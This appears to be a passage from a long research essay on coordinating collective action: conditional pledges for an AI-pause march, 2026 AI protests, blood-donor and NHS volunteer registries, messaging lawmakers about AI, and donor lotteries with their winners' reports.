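Other studies have found different results. In *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements* (2022), Anselm Hager and colleagues gave supporters of two opposed German movements either a low or a high official estimate of their own side's turnout. Right-leaning supporters were less willing to protest when they expected a larger crowd, while left-leaning supporters were more willing. The researchers attributed the difference to stronger social motives on the left. Felipe González's *Collective action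 in networks* (2020), a study of Chile's 2011 student protests, found a pattern much like Granovetter's. Students followed their schoolmates in skipping school on protest days only once more than about 40% of their network was doing it.

These results may mean that people care less about total turnout than about whether their friends will be there. The Hong Kong and climate experiments told people about a large group of mostly strangers, while González measured how people who knew one another behaved. A later Hong Kong experiment fits this reading. In *Persistent Political Engagement* (2021), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues paid randomly chosen students for a task that required them to attend one protest. The payment made them more likely to attend another a year later, but only if many of their classmates had also received it. That supports building up through smaller marches, provided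 that whole groups of friends come to the first one.

None of these experiments tested a conditional pledge, and in each of them the protest was going ahead whatever the participants did. Someone who thinks a march needs 100,000 signatures to happen has more reason to commit than someone who hears that a march is already certain to be large. But that reason disappears once 100,000 people have signed. The organisers would then have to announce that 100,000 other people are coming, and similar news kept some Hong Kong students at home. The organisers might do better to tell each signer which friends have signed, or how many people from the same town.

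### Pledges that reached their number

PledgeBank, which the British charity mySociety ran from 2005 to 2015, let anyone write a promise in the form "I will do this, but only if this many other people do too". In one of its best-known pledges, people promised £5 a month to a new British digital rights organisation if 1,000 others did the same. The pledge filled within months and led to the Open Rights Group, which still exists. However, PledgeBank could not make anyone act, and it counted a pledge as successful once enough people had signed, whether or not they kept their promises.

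The Free State Project shows how large the difference can be. In 2001 its founder, Jason Sorens, proposed that enough libertarians move to one small state to influence its politics, and the members later chose New Hampshire. Signers promised to move within five years of the 20,000th signature, which came in February 2016. By the project's own count, nearly 2,000 people had moved by then and about 6,200 by 2022, after the five years were up. That is 31% of 20,000, and the share of signers who kept their promise may be lower, because some movers joined after the list was full.

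Moving house is a much bigger commitment than a weekend in Washington, so 31% is probably too low a forecast for the march. But the organisers want 100,000 marchers and are counting pledges. One commenter objected that even with 30 days' notice, fewer than half of all possible dates would be manageable. If half of the signers could come, 100,000 pledges would produce 50,000 marchers, and the organisers would need 200,000 pledges to be reasonably sure of reaching their target. The designer considered adding a button for people who were only 80% likely to attend, but decided that it would complicate the page and expected most signers to mean something like that anyway. People who never signed would also turn up, particularly those who live nearby, and might make up for some of the absentees.

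The Free State Project also shows that a threshold need not hold back people who are willing to act without it. Some people moved years before the list was full, so the organisers could show later signers that the plan was real.

### Marches without a condition

Several groups held AI protests in 2026 without requiring a minimum turnout. Stop the AI Race, a San Francisco group, organised the first of that city's larger marches on 21 March. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported dozens of protesters. In *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, one of the speakers estimated about 150, and noticed that almost everyone had come because they knew someone else who was going and that flyers and posters had brought in hardly anyone.

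Stop The AI Race asked people to register for its next march, on Saturday 11 July, and to bring a sign and a friend. Mission Local's *Photos* (2026) reported hundreds of marchers, and Sloan's *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) put the crowd in the low hundreds.

Sloan would not have joined a march against AI in general, but came because this march's demand was clear and achievable. It asked the head of every major AI lab to promise to pause the development of frontier models if every other major lab credibly does the same. This is a conditional pledge that requires every major lab to take part, so no company would have to stop alone, and none could keep going while the others stopped. The marchers did not make their own attendance conditional on others attending.

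The protests on working days were smaller. *Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026) announced a march for Thursday 17 September, days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed slowing down. Despite that publicity, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reported about two dozen people. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* then called on people across the United States to walk out on Tuesday 20 October. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders had founded Irreplaceable that summer, and it listed 18 partner groups, including Public Citizen and National Nurses United. Anyone who signed up would learn the location of the nearest protest.

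KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* reported protests in 50 cities and on college campuses, and about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026) reported dozens of people at one college north of New York City. If each of the 50 cities had drawn 50 people, the total would have been 2,500, a fortieth of the Washington threshold.

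In November, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic as its shares began trading, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026). The largest of these protests was in London on Saturday 21 November, when about 1,000 people marched from near the BBC's headquarters towards Downing Street, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. About as many people had signed the Washington pledge by May.

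San Francisco's figures don't show the steady growth expected if small marches lead to larger ones. Attendance perhaps doubled between March and July, fell to two dozen in September and October, and passed 100 again in November. The day of the week may explain much of this, and the groups and their demands also differed. The figures don't support waiting for a larger march either. In July, a few hundred people marched past three companies' offices and got press coverage, which wouldn't have happened if they had waited for 100,000 people to pledge.

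### What an unmet threshold costs

The unfilled pledge has cost its signers almost nothing, since nobody has booked a flight or tied up any money. The organisers have also spent little. The designer described the page as cheap to set up and said that MIRI might decide later whether to push hard for the march.

If supporters come to think of the Washington march as the one that matters, they may skip smaller ones, though there is no evidence that this has happened. The page also shows every visitor that only about 1% of the necessary people have signed. This gives the impression of weak support that the organisers feared a small march would give, and without a deadline the count stays up indefinitely. They could hide it until it reached a respectable number, as some petition sites do, but then nobody would see it growing.

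The count of 1,056 understates support for several reasons. The organisers have barely advertised the pledge. One person in the discussion agreed with the demand but not with the organisers' certainty that everyone will die. Another had signed despite similar doubts, and suspected that the wording put people off. The designer expects a march of this size to need a broader message. The count also leaves out anyone who would march in their own city but not in Washington. Because the page offers a single threshold, it can't distinguish someone who would march with 500 others from someone who needs 100,000.

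A conditional pledge could fill a march if the form also asked each signer for the smallest march they would join. Suppose 5,000 people sign, of whom 400 would join a march of any size, 1,100 want at least 1,000 people, and 3,500 want at least 10,000. A single threshold of 100,000 would produce no march. With these answers, the organisers could see that the first two groups are enough for a march of 1,500, and they could hold it while recruiting for the larger one. If the form also asked for each signer's city, they could do the same calculation for each city, which would provide the local thresholds some commenters wanted.

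A march can nearly always use more people, so its organisers can invite everyone who qualifies, unlike the organisers of work that can use only a limited number of people.

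## How do pledge-then-call registries avoid calling too many people?

A blood bank can use only a limited number of donors each week, because donated blood keeps for three to six weeks. *Redesigning Markets for Blood Donations*, a conference abstract, explains that many blood banks run short even though enough people are willing to give, and that some have too much after a terrorist attack, hurricane or earthquake. After 11 September 2001, many Americans gave blood for survivors, who turned out to need very little, and blood banks later threw a lot of it away.

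People in a pledge-then-call registry agree in advance to help, and an organiser tracks the need and decides whom to call and when. In a shortage, the organiser calls only as many members as are needed, tells the others they can stay at home, and lets those who helped rest before calling them again. Most members therefore do nothing on any given day, whereas signers of MIRI's march pledge expect to go all at once.

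### How many people to call

Not everyone who agreed to help will do so when called. The response rate is the share of people called who then act. If a blood bank needs 40 donors and its response rate is 25%, it has to call 160 people to get 40 on average, but it will still get fewer than 40 nearly half the time.

Calling 200 people yields 50 donors on average, ten more than the 40 needed. If members decide independently, the standard deviation is about 6, and the chance of getting fewer than 40 is about 4%.

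Calling in stages protects almost as well against a shortfall and leaves less surplus. Suppose the blood bank first calls 120 people and 30 agree. It needs ten more, so it calls another 60, of whom 15 will agree on average. If only 25 had agreed at first, it would have called more people in the second stage.

| Plan | Calls, on average | Donors, on average | Chance of fewer than 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
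| 160 at once | 160 | 40 | 46% |
| 200 at once | 200 | 50 | 4% |
| 120, then a second batch sized by the answers | 180 | 45 | 5% |
| One at a time until 40 agree | 160 | 40 | none, if the list is long enough |

Adding stages always reduces the surplus, but the organiser has to wait for answers after each one. A blood bank with three weeks has time for several stages, while a campaign with a vote tomorrow has time for only one.

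Calling in stages also protects an organiser who has misjudged the response rate, which is probably the more common problem. If the true rate is 20%, calling 200 people brings in 40 on average and falls short about as often as calling 160 did before. An organiser who calls 120 first and gets 24 can see the mistake and call about 110 more.

However, members who know about the stages may be less willing to help, because they expect the organiser to ask somebody else if they refuse. Slonim and Wang, in *Market Design for Altruistic Supply*, compared three registries in a laboratory game in which the need varied at random and helping cost some people more than others. All three registries greatly reduced both needless help and shortages. One kept asking members until somebody helped, while the other two asked exactly one member for each person in need. Fewer people joined those two, but those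 who did were more likely to help.

### Australian blood donors

The main test outside the laboratory began in 2012 with the Australian Red Cross Blood Service. Hospitals need about the same amount of blood all year, but fewer people give in winter, so the service makes three to four times as many appeals in August and September as in other months. In *Redesigning the Market for Volunteers*, Heger, Slonim and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 13,561 people who had last given blood between two and four years earlier to groups.

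Between April and June 2012, callers asked one group to give blood, invited another to join a registry, and made both requests to a third, while the rest got no call. Callers promised that the Blood Service would contact registry members only when it needed their blood type, once or twice a year. Anyone who declined to join the registry could join a second list, whose members would be called only when less than three days' supply remained.

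Only about a third of the people invited to the registry picked up the phone. Two thirds of them joined the main list, or 22% of everyone invited. The invitation didn't discourage immediate donations. Among people who answered, 18.0% of those asked both to join the registry and to donate gave blood at that stage, against 16.9% of those asked only to donate.

The second round of calls came during the winter shortage, from July to September, and in March 2013. The cleanest comparison is between people who had heard both requests in the first round and people who had heard only the request to donate. It includes everyone invited, whether or not they joined:

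| Gave blood after the second round | Not invited to the registry | Invited to the registry |
|---|---|---|
| Within 3 weeks | 3% | 5% |
| In weeks 4 to 12 | 2% | 2% |
| Before the next contact, about 9 months later | 12% | 13% |

The difference in the first three weeks is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference over nine months could easily be. The registry therefore brought in more blood in the weeks after a call, when the Blood Service wanted it, but had no detectable effect on the nine-month total.

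People who had joined the main list were twice as likely to give within three weeks as people who were never invited. Much of that gap comes from selection, since people who refused both lists gave less than the uninvited group. A list of people likely to say yes is still useful to an organiser, even if joining it made nobody more likely to give.

Members were also more likely to give when callers said that supplies were critically low. About 25% gave within three weeks, compared with 9% of members who heard the standard appeal. Among people never invited to the registry, the figures were 7% and 4%. The 25% comes from fewer than 150 people, but it suggests that members believed the promise that they would be called only when there was a real need. An organiser who called them without a real need would probably lose that advantage.

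Heger and colleagues think the registry appealed to people who care mainly about whether their blood is useful, and to people who give more reliably once they have made a promise. Members' donation rate rose by about six percentage points between the first call and the second, compared with three points among people whom callers had only asked to donate. Some members may just have wanted fewer appeals. The researchers found little sign of this but could not test it properly.

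They also estimated how many calls the Blood Service would need to get 100 donations within three weeks. The average was 958 calls to members or 1,949 to people outside the registry. To be 90% sure of 100 donations, it would need 2,662 calls to members or 8,321 to others. These last two figures are much higher than the arithmetic above would give. If members always responded at their average rate of 10.4%, about 1,080 calls would be enough. The figure of 2,662 seems to allow for a response rate that might be as low as 3.8%. At the average rate, 2,662 calls would bring in about 277 donations, 177 more than needed. Calling in stages would avoid most of that surplus.

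The Blood Service kept the registry after the study. Setting it up cost little because callers added the invitation to appeals they were already making. Heger and colleagues also mention that many Scandinavian blood services publish their current stocks of each blood type online. Donors can see from these figures when to come, but not how many others are already on their way.

### Three volunteers for every place

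In March 2020 the National Health Service in England asked for 250,000 volunteers to deliver food and medicine, drive patients to appointments and telephone people who were isolating. 750,000 came forward in six days, and the NHS paused recruitment. Royal Voluntary Service, the charity that ran the scheme, reports that 590,633 of them were approved and 491,813 logged on to the app that handed out tasks.

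By 22 May the scheme had received only about 200,000 requests, and The Independent calculated that at least 400,000 approved volunteers had not yet done anything. The scheme limited how many people it called for each task, which prevented too many volunteers from going to the same patient. But it didn't limit how many people joined, and most of them had not been called.

NHS England's *Volunteers are vital for the future of the NHS* argues for a large registry. Volunteers switched themselves on and off duty, an app looked for someone close by, and they completed over 98% of tasks because there was always a volunteer nearby. This is a good argument when errands can come up in any street, since the registry then needs members in almost every street, but it is weaker for work that people can do from anywhere.

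The list also had uses that nobody had planned. The scheme began as a short-term response, but the vaccination programme led to its extension and to new roles, according to NHS England's *NHS volunteer responders*. In the roughly five years before it closed, volunteers completed more than 2.7 million tasks and more than 392,000 shifts as stewards, according to Royal Voluntary Service's *NHS and Care Volunteer Responders*.

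LSE's *Volunteering in the NHS Covid-19 Volunteer Responders programme* reports that taking part significantly increased volunteers' overall life satisfaction. It counted nearly 436,000 volunteers who had gone on duty and more than 1.9 million tasks, or about four tasks each. Because there was a surplus of volunteers, the researchers could compare people who had received tasks with people who had signed up and were still waiting. Those still waiting missed both the work and the increase in life satisfaction.

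A later version of the scheme also received too few requests. King's College London's *Volunteers in adult social care* reports that more than 30,000 people had registered by September 2023, but the organisers closed the social care part of the scheme the following spring because it received so few requests. It is often easier to recruit volunteers than to get overstretched staff to ask for them.

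### Promises fade

Some people on an old list won't respond because they have moved, changed their phone numbers or lost interest. The Australian researchers left out anyone who had last given blood more than four years earlier, because they expected many of those contact details to be out of date. Even so, about two thirds of the people they tried to invite did not answer. In the NHS scheme, which recruited people at the height of a national emergency, about one in six approved volunteers never logged on to the app.

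Suppose a registry loses 10% of its willing members every three months and its organiser doesn't notice. After two years, 43% of them are left, and the response rate has fallen from 25% to about 11%. Calling 160 people would once have brought in 40 helpers but now brings in 17. The organiser can prevent this by asking members to renew their promise every few months and removing those who don't reply. This shortens the list but makes the response rate easier to predict.

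Registries can also give members small tasks between calls, which keeps their details current and shows the organiser who is still active. But the tasks use up some of members' patience, and if they aren't needed, members may stop treating a call as urgent.

### Messages to lawmakers about AI

Several groups send supporters small, regular tasks on AI policy. One is ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Its *How You Can Help* offers tools for emailing, writing to or calling lawmakers in one to three minutes, and recommends the service MicroCommit to people who can spare five minutes a week. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, also directs supporters to weekly MicroCommit tasks in *Get Involved*.

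These groups publish totals but hardly any response rates. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, reports that more than 30,000 people used ControlAI's tools to send over 160,000 messages to US and UK lawmakers between December 2024 and January 2026, or about five each. *Our impact*, from Torchbearer Community, the volunteer group that built MicroCommit, lists more than 1,500 users and 8,500 "requests reviewed", which is fewer than six per user. Without the number of requests each user received, outsiders can't tell whether most users answer every week or most stopped after the first month.

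The best available substitute comes from a company that sells software for such campaigns. VoterVoice (2025) reports that in 2024 recipients opened 39.2% of the advocacy emails sent through its system and acted on 6.9%. At that rate, an organiser who wants 50 messages would have to email about 725 people.

lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, gives the clearest estimate of results. By May 2026, 125 British parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Subscribers in the UK had sent more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza's estimate is that these alone won about 5 to 10 of the signatures. The rest came mostly from more than 160 meetings, after which nearly half of the parliamentarians who had not already supported the campaign signed. The article's authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which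 works with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest.

On those figures, one signature took between 1,000 and 2,000 emails, or roughly 17 to 100 hours of supporters' time at one to three minutes per email. The three staff who worked on Parliament for 16 months spent about 65 hours per signature. The two methods may take about the same number of hours, although the staff are paid and the emails may also have helped with some of the meetings.

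A promise to do one thing is a poor predictor of whether someone will do another. lgonza notes that Greenpeace UK's Climate Vote campaign collected 223,737 voters' pledges before the 2024 election, but its supporters sent only 10,315 emails to candidates, or fewer than five per hundred pledges. A registry for contacting lawmakers should ask people to pledge specifically to contact lawmakers.

### Do identical messages move a lawmaker's office?

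Americans send Congress more than 81 million messages a year, as Noveck (2025) told a House subcommittee. That is about 150,000 per member, or some 600 every working day, and the number of staff who read them has been shrinking. Most offices sort messages by topic and count them, so a copied message usually adds one to a tally.

ModernAction, an advocacy platform, cites surveys in which 92% of congressional staff said that individual messages influence an undecided lawmaker, while 56% said the same of form letters. In another survey, about 70% of offices said that fewer than 50 personalised messages could make an undecided member consider a request. Staff were giving opinions about their own offices and may overstate how much they listen.

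Field experiments on state legislators are stronger evidence. Daniel Bergan had supporters of a bill email randomly selected New Hampshire legislators, which raised support on the key votes by about 20 percentage points. In a similar experiment in Michigan, calls from constituents raised support by about 12 points. ModernAction also cites a Yale experiment in which legislators who saw a survey of opinion in their own district voted in line with it, while the votes of those who didn't see it were unrelated to what their constituents wanted. But a survey gives better information than a pile of copied emails, and there is little comparable evidence from Congress, whose members hear from far more people than state legislators do.

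Software has also made copied messages harder to recognise. Futurism reports that in 2025 more than 20,000 comments opposing proposed rules reached a Southern California air-quality regulator through CiviClick. The platform advertises an AI message generator that automatically varies the wording. If offices start to assume that software wrote every message, personal wording will lose some of its value, and phone calls, meetings and details only a local person would know will matter more.

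When a federal agency takes public comments on a rule, an organiser should call only a few registry members who know different parts of the subject. The agency weighs the arguments in the comments and doesn't treat them as votes, so the hundredth copy of an argument adds almost nothing. In September 2026, for example, the National Consumer Law Center asked people to oppose a petition to the Federal Communications Commission that would let political campaigns make automated calls to mobile phones without consent, including calls with AI-generated voices (Rouzer, 2026, *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*). For that petition, an organiser could call a telephone engineer and someone who runs election campaigns.

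### Lawmaker, district and date

To avoid calling people unnecessarily, an organiser needs to know which lawmakers are undecided, which supporters live in their districts, and when the decision is due. Suppose a committee of 12 will vote on a bill in three weeks, and seven of its members have announced their votes. The registry has 400 supporters in each of the 12 districts. At VoterVoice's 6.9% rate, an alert to all 4,800 would produce about 330 messages, but only about 140 would go to undecided members. Alerting only the 2,000 supporters in the five undecided members' districts would produce the same 140 messages and leave the other 2,800 supporters available for the next vote.

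Even so, each undecided office would get about 28 messages, well short of 50. Supporters elsewhere can't fill the gap the way blood donors in another city can, because offices check whether a message comes from a constituent. ControlAI has more than 200,000 people on its mailing list, about three quarters of them in the United States, or about 345 per House district on average. Emailing them all once would produce about 24 messages per district. The organiser would have to raise the response rate or ask more than once, and the Australian results suggest that rare calls with a specific and urgent reason would do better than a weekly task.

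A close deadline can rule out most plans. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported on 11 September that dozens of members of Congress were calling for urgent action on AI, after a former Anthropic researcher warned that the technology could kill everyone. The House had four more days in session before the November election. The forum post *Idea* proposes a newsletter that would send readers a monthly batch of calls to make and rules to comment on. The newsletter would have missed those four days unless an issue went out that week.

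Existing tools record part of what an organiser needs. 5 Calls, a US nonprofit that gives people phone numbers and scripts for calling Congress, has logged more than 7 million calls and publishes them by state and by representative. With that record, an organiser could stop asking people to call an office that has already received enough calls. The site itself uses a less precise signal, marking issues as needing calls. In September, it marked all of its dozen featured issues this way, including *Demand Federal Regulation of AI* and a bill to require a kill switch for AI systems.

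Other tools show only a national total. Resistbot's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, a shared letter to the Senate, had 645 signers and a goal of 1,000. The signers averaged about 13 per state, but a reader in Ohio can't tell whether Ohio's senators have heard from 50 people or from none.

The groups also can't see one another's requests, so they can't tell when another group has just asked the same supporter to act. ControlAI, PauseAI, MIRI, 5 Calls and Resistbot all help people contact lawmakers about AI, and someone on several of their lists may get several requests about the same bill in one week. Torchbearer Community is building tools to track and coordinate citizens' contacts with their representatives. It is also building a version of MicroCommit for whole organisations.

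## What has the evidence from donor lotteries shown?

A donor who gives $2,000 a year has little reason to spend a week deciding where to give it. Assurance contracts, pledges and registries don't change that, because each contributor still has to judge the projects alone. In a donor lottery, only the winner, who directs the whole pool, has to do the research.

### Fifty donors and one week of research

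Suppose 50 donors put in $2,000 each. Each has a 1 in 50 chance of directing the full $100,000, so the expected amount each directs is still $2,000. Suppose also that a week of research takes time that a donor values at $2,000 and makes the money 20% more effective.

| | Giving alone | Entering the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Expected sum directed | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected cost of research | $2,000 | $40 |
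| Expected gain from research | $400 | $400 |

A donor giving alone would spend $2,000 on research to gain $400, so it wouldn't be worth doing. Lottery entrants get the same average gain for a fiftieth of the cost. Research is worthwhile whenever the improvement on the whole pot is worth more than the time, which here means any pot above $10,000. A bigger pot justifies more research, so with $100,000, a second week would be worth doing even if it added only three percentage points.

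An entrant's prospects don't depend on who else enters. Even if the other 49 entrants would all waste the money, the entrant still has a 2% chance of directing $100,000 well, which is worth as much as directing $2,000 well for certain. The others would have wasted their own $98,000 without the lottery too.

The table assumes that a dollar does about as much good in a large grant as in a small gift. If the winner's favourite project can use only $20,000, the rest has to go to other projects, which may be worse and will need their own research. But a lottery has an advantage when a charity needs a minimum sum to act. A commenter on *Mildly Against Donor Lotteries* (Kaufman, 2022) points out that $2,000 may sit in a charity's bank account until enough arrives to pay a salary, while $200,000 lets the charity hire someone now.

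Donors also have to tolerate risk. Someone who entered the 50-person lottery every year for 40 years would have a 45% chance of never winning. That shouldn't matter to donors who care only about the average amount of good they do. In *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin*, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that such donors can use lotteries to make better marginal grants than the largest foundations. At worst, he thinks, they can do as well as a foundation by funding projects it would otherwise have funded, which frees its money for other grants.

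The draw must also be honest, and the winner has to research where to give. Even if the winner does no research, the other 49 donors save the time they would have spent choosing. Donors can pool gifts to charities this way but not gifts to political candidates, because US law caps what each person may give and forbids giving in someone else's name.

### Raffles raise money and donor lotteries don't

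The winner of a donor lottery gets only the right to direct money that the entrants had already decided to give away, so the lottery raises nothing extra. In a charity raffle, the winner keeps a prize, and the organiser hopes to raise more than people would otherwise give.

In 2000 the economist John Morgan showed why a raffle can raise more than asking for donations, even after paying for the prize. Suppose ten people would each get 40 cents of benefit from every dollar spent on a local park. A dollar then produces $4 of benefit, but nobody gives, because the giver gets back only 40 cents. If an organiser instead sells raffle tickets for a $100 prize and spends whatever is left on the park, each dollar also buys a chance at the prize. People keep buying until the extra chance is worth only 60 cents, the part of the dollar they don't get back through the park. By then each has spent $15,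 for a total of $150, which covers the prize and leaves $50 for the park.

Every ticket lowers the other buyers' chances of winning, which offsets the benefit they get from the buyer's contribution to the park. Without a raffle, people ignore the benefit to others and give too little. Morgan and Martin Sefton tested the idea in a laboratory, also in 2000. Groups provided more of a shared good through a raffle than through voluntary contributions, and larger prizes raised more.

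### Seventeen draws

Shulman had already written about lotteries as a way for small donors to get the advantages of large ones. In *Creating a donor-advised fund lottery* (2016), he proposed a practical version. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which a donor recommends grants over time. Setting up a lottery costs too much for one small donor, but many donors could share a single fund.

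That December, *Donor lotteries* (Shulman, 2016) gave the example of Alice, who bets her $1,000 with a richer donor. She gets a 1% chance of directing $100,000, and if she loses, the richer donor directs her $1,000. If she wins and wants to start an organisation that needs $1 million, she can make a second bet with someone richer still.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, provided the fund for the first real lottery. He planned a $100,000 pot and would have carried the risk himself for a 1% fee, but he cut the pot to the $45,650 that 18 people had put in, which guaranteed that one of them would win, and dropped the fee. Organising it took him three or four hours.

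Christiano gave each entrant a range of numbers proportional to their stake. To keep the draw honest, he took the winning number from a random number that a US government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published at noon on 15 January 2017. He also posted a digital fingerprint of the terms beforehand, so that anyone could detect a later change. The winner, Timothy Telleen-Lawton, had put in $5,050 and had an 11% chance.

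Christiano thought future lotteries should use displacement on purpose. If he already planned to give MIRI $100,000, entrants could send their stakes straight to MIRI and he could reduce his own gift by the same amount. The money would end up in his fund without anyone having to pay into it.

Shulman and Christiano then handed the lottery to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports a movement that seeks the most effective ways to help others. Its grantmaking programme, EA Funds, ran later rounds. By November 2022, Giving What We Can, a charity that asks people to pledge part of their income, was running the lottery (Kuhn and Baka, 2022, *The 2022 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open*). The pots below come from Christiano's terms and from Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery*.

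| Draw | Pots | Known entrants and winners |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | $45,650 | 18 entrants; Timothy Telleen-Lawton won |
| January 2018 | $100,000 | Adam Gleave won |
| January 2019 | $500,000 and $100,000 | Ross Rheingans-Yoo won the larger |
| January 2020 | $500,000 and $100,000 | — |
| January 2021 | $500,000, $100,000 and $20,000 | — |
| January 2022 | $2 million, $500,000 and $100,000 | Two winners directed $2.5 million |
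| January 2023 | $2 million, $500,000 and $100,000 | — |
| January 2024 | $100,000 | — |
| January 2025 | $200,000 | 21 entrants; an anonymous donor won |

The $2.5 million figure comes from the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Donor lotteries*. The 16 pots since 2018 add up to $7.42 million, but Giving What We Can's *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) reports only $4.7 million in winnings. This is probably because the organisers fixed the size of each pot in advance, so entrants didn't always hold all the chances of winning. A backstop funder holds the rest, as the richer donor does in Alice's case.

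*The 2024 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open* (Baka, Kuhn and Buonanno, 2024) reports that entrants in the previous draw put $108,578 towards a $200,000 pot, so there was a 54% chance that one of them would win. One did, so the backstop had to cover the remaining $91,422. If none had, the backstop would normally have directed the entrants' money.

The largest pot had fallen from $2 million in January 2023 to $100,000 a year later. In December 2024 Baka and colleagues were looking for new backstop funders and expected to offer bigger pots if they found enough money. But Giving What We Can retired the lottery in April 2025 to concentrate on its pledge, and said it was in early talks with EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism about a successor. In December 2025 Lorenzo Buonanno, who had helped announce the last lottery, said that Giving What We Can would not run one for 2025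 but that people could organise their own. No public successor seems to have appeared in 2026.

### What the winners did

Telleen-Lawton made two grants. In *Donor Lottery Debrief* (Telleen-Lawton, 2020), he says that with about $5,000 he would have spent a couple of hours choosing among organisations he already knew, but with about $46,000 he looked for projects that would do something different because of his money.

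The first recipient was the Czech Association for Effective Altruism, a volunteer group that had lost its director to a paid job elsewhere. In 2017 Telleen-Lawton gave it $25,000, about twice as much as its next largest donation, to pay for one full-time post. From conversations with Jan Kulveit, one of the group's leaders, he concluded that without the gift it would have taken at least eight months longer to hire anyone. The estimate depends on the recipient's own view, but the group did need a minimum sum before it could hire. Eighteen separate gifts averaging $2,500 would probably not have reached a small group in Prague at the same time.

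It is also the clearest link between these lotteries and AI safety. The association went on to help organise a summer school on AI alignment and a research programme on AI safety, and it won money from larger funders. However, Telleen-Lawton chose the association for its people and projects in general, and he doesn't claim that his grant was the only cause of what followed.

He gave the remaining $23,500 in 2020 to Epidemic Forecasting, which offered governments predictions about Covid-19. The group was deciding how many forecasters and engineers it could afford to hire, and larger funders might have taken much longer to commit. By August, a Vox article had cited the group's research, and drug companies had shortlisted the group to help design vaccine trials. It was still too early to say what the grant had achieved.

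Telleen-Lawton took a little over three years to give everything away. If a gift loses 5% of its value for each year of waiting, a three-year delay reduces a 20% improvement to about 3%. He also thinks he would have earned at least $5,000 more if he had paid attention to how the money was invested. He considers his largest mistake to be not telling people he had money to give. Neither recipient knew until he or a friend found them.

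Rheingans-Yoo, a trader in Hong Kong, had ten times as much to direct. He expected to fund work on the far future, which includes AI safety, or on building the effective altruism movement. *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 1* (Rheingans-Yoo, 2020) explains why he did neither at first. Large donors already knew the main far-future organisations, and he expected people with cryptocurrency fortunes to give those organisations more. He also lived far from the communities in London and the San Francisco Bay Area and had no private knowledge of the people involved. He instead gave $165,000 to the European and Asia-Pacific branches of the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. His forecast about cryptocurrency held until November 2022, when the exchange FTX collapsed and one of the largest far-future funders shut down as a result.

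His next grants went to the pandemic, as *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 2* (Rheingans-Yoo, 2020) describes:

| Recipient | Grant | His judgement in December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants, quick funding for Covid-19 research | $100,000 | Should have been larger |
| COVID-END, which reduced duplicated reviews of evidence | $80,000 | Not followed up; no longer a strong opportunity |
| The Bottleneck Fund, small water and sanitation projects | $15,000 | Still liked the approach |
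| A consultant researching further options | $6,400 | A good bet, but nothing it found was worth funding |

He spent about an hour looking at what Fast Grants had funded and less than two hours looking into the scientists who reviewed its applications. He also relied on years of reading its leader, the economist Tyler Cowen. A professional funder might have checked more, but he believes that applying the same rigour to every grant would have delayed his grants by months and made them less useful. Even so, $133,600 of the $500,000 was still unspent nearly two years after the draw, and he wished he had moved faster by asking for proposals as soon as he won.

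Gleave, who later co-founded the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, wrote *2017 donor lottery report* (Gleave, 2018) partly to help other donors, because several of his recipients still needed money. He also explained how he would later judge his grants. One grant went to ALLFED, a young group that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Rheingans-Yoo modelled his report on Gleave's and acknowledged that it fell short.

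Buonanno, who won a $500,000 lottery and later helped to run one, has said more about how winning affected him than about his grants. He learned basic ideas such as population ethics only after he won. The size of the pot gave him a reason to ask experts whether particular funds were reliable, and he concluded that one he might otherwise have given to probably wasn't at the time. He called himself extremely biased and thought he would need about five years to judge the experience properly.

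Four accounts out of 17 draws are a small and probably favourable sample. Reports are voluntary, and some people have told organisers that they hesitated to enter because they didn't want to write one. *Donor Lotteries Aren't Worth the Effort* notes that the most recent published report covers the 2018–19 lottery. The winners' time figures are recollections that cover only part of the work, so nobody can check the assumption that a week of research improves a grant by 20%. The comparison that matters is with where the losers would have sent the money, and the reports don't show that.

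Organisers could have made that comparison cheaply. Before the draw, they could have asked every entrant where they would give their stake that day. A few years later, an outsider could have scored those choices and the winner's grants without knowing which were which. One draw would prove little, but 17 might have shown whether the winners' grants were usually better than the entrants' choices.

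### What the other donors lose

Kaufman, a well-known donor who gives away much of what he earns, accepts the arithmetic but thinks lotteries do slight harm overall. If a friend asked where he gave this year, he would have to say that he traded $10,000 for a 1% chance of directing $1 million and lost. The friend might conclude that he gambled his donation away. Even a friend who understood would learn nothing about which charities are good. Losers also have less reason to keep learning about charities.

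Christiano replied that entrants should still decide where they would give and send perhaps 10% there directly. In the 50-person example, a donor who does this keeps $200 for a visible gift, and the chance of winning falls from 2% to 1.8%. Buonanno would split the money evenly between the lottery and a direct gift. Either way, the donor can answer the friend's question but has to do some of the research that the lottery was meant to save.

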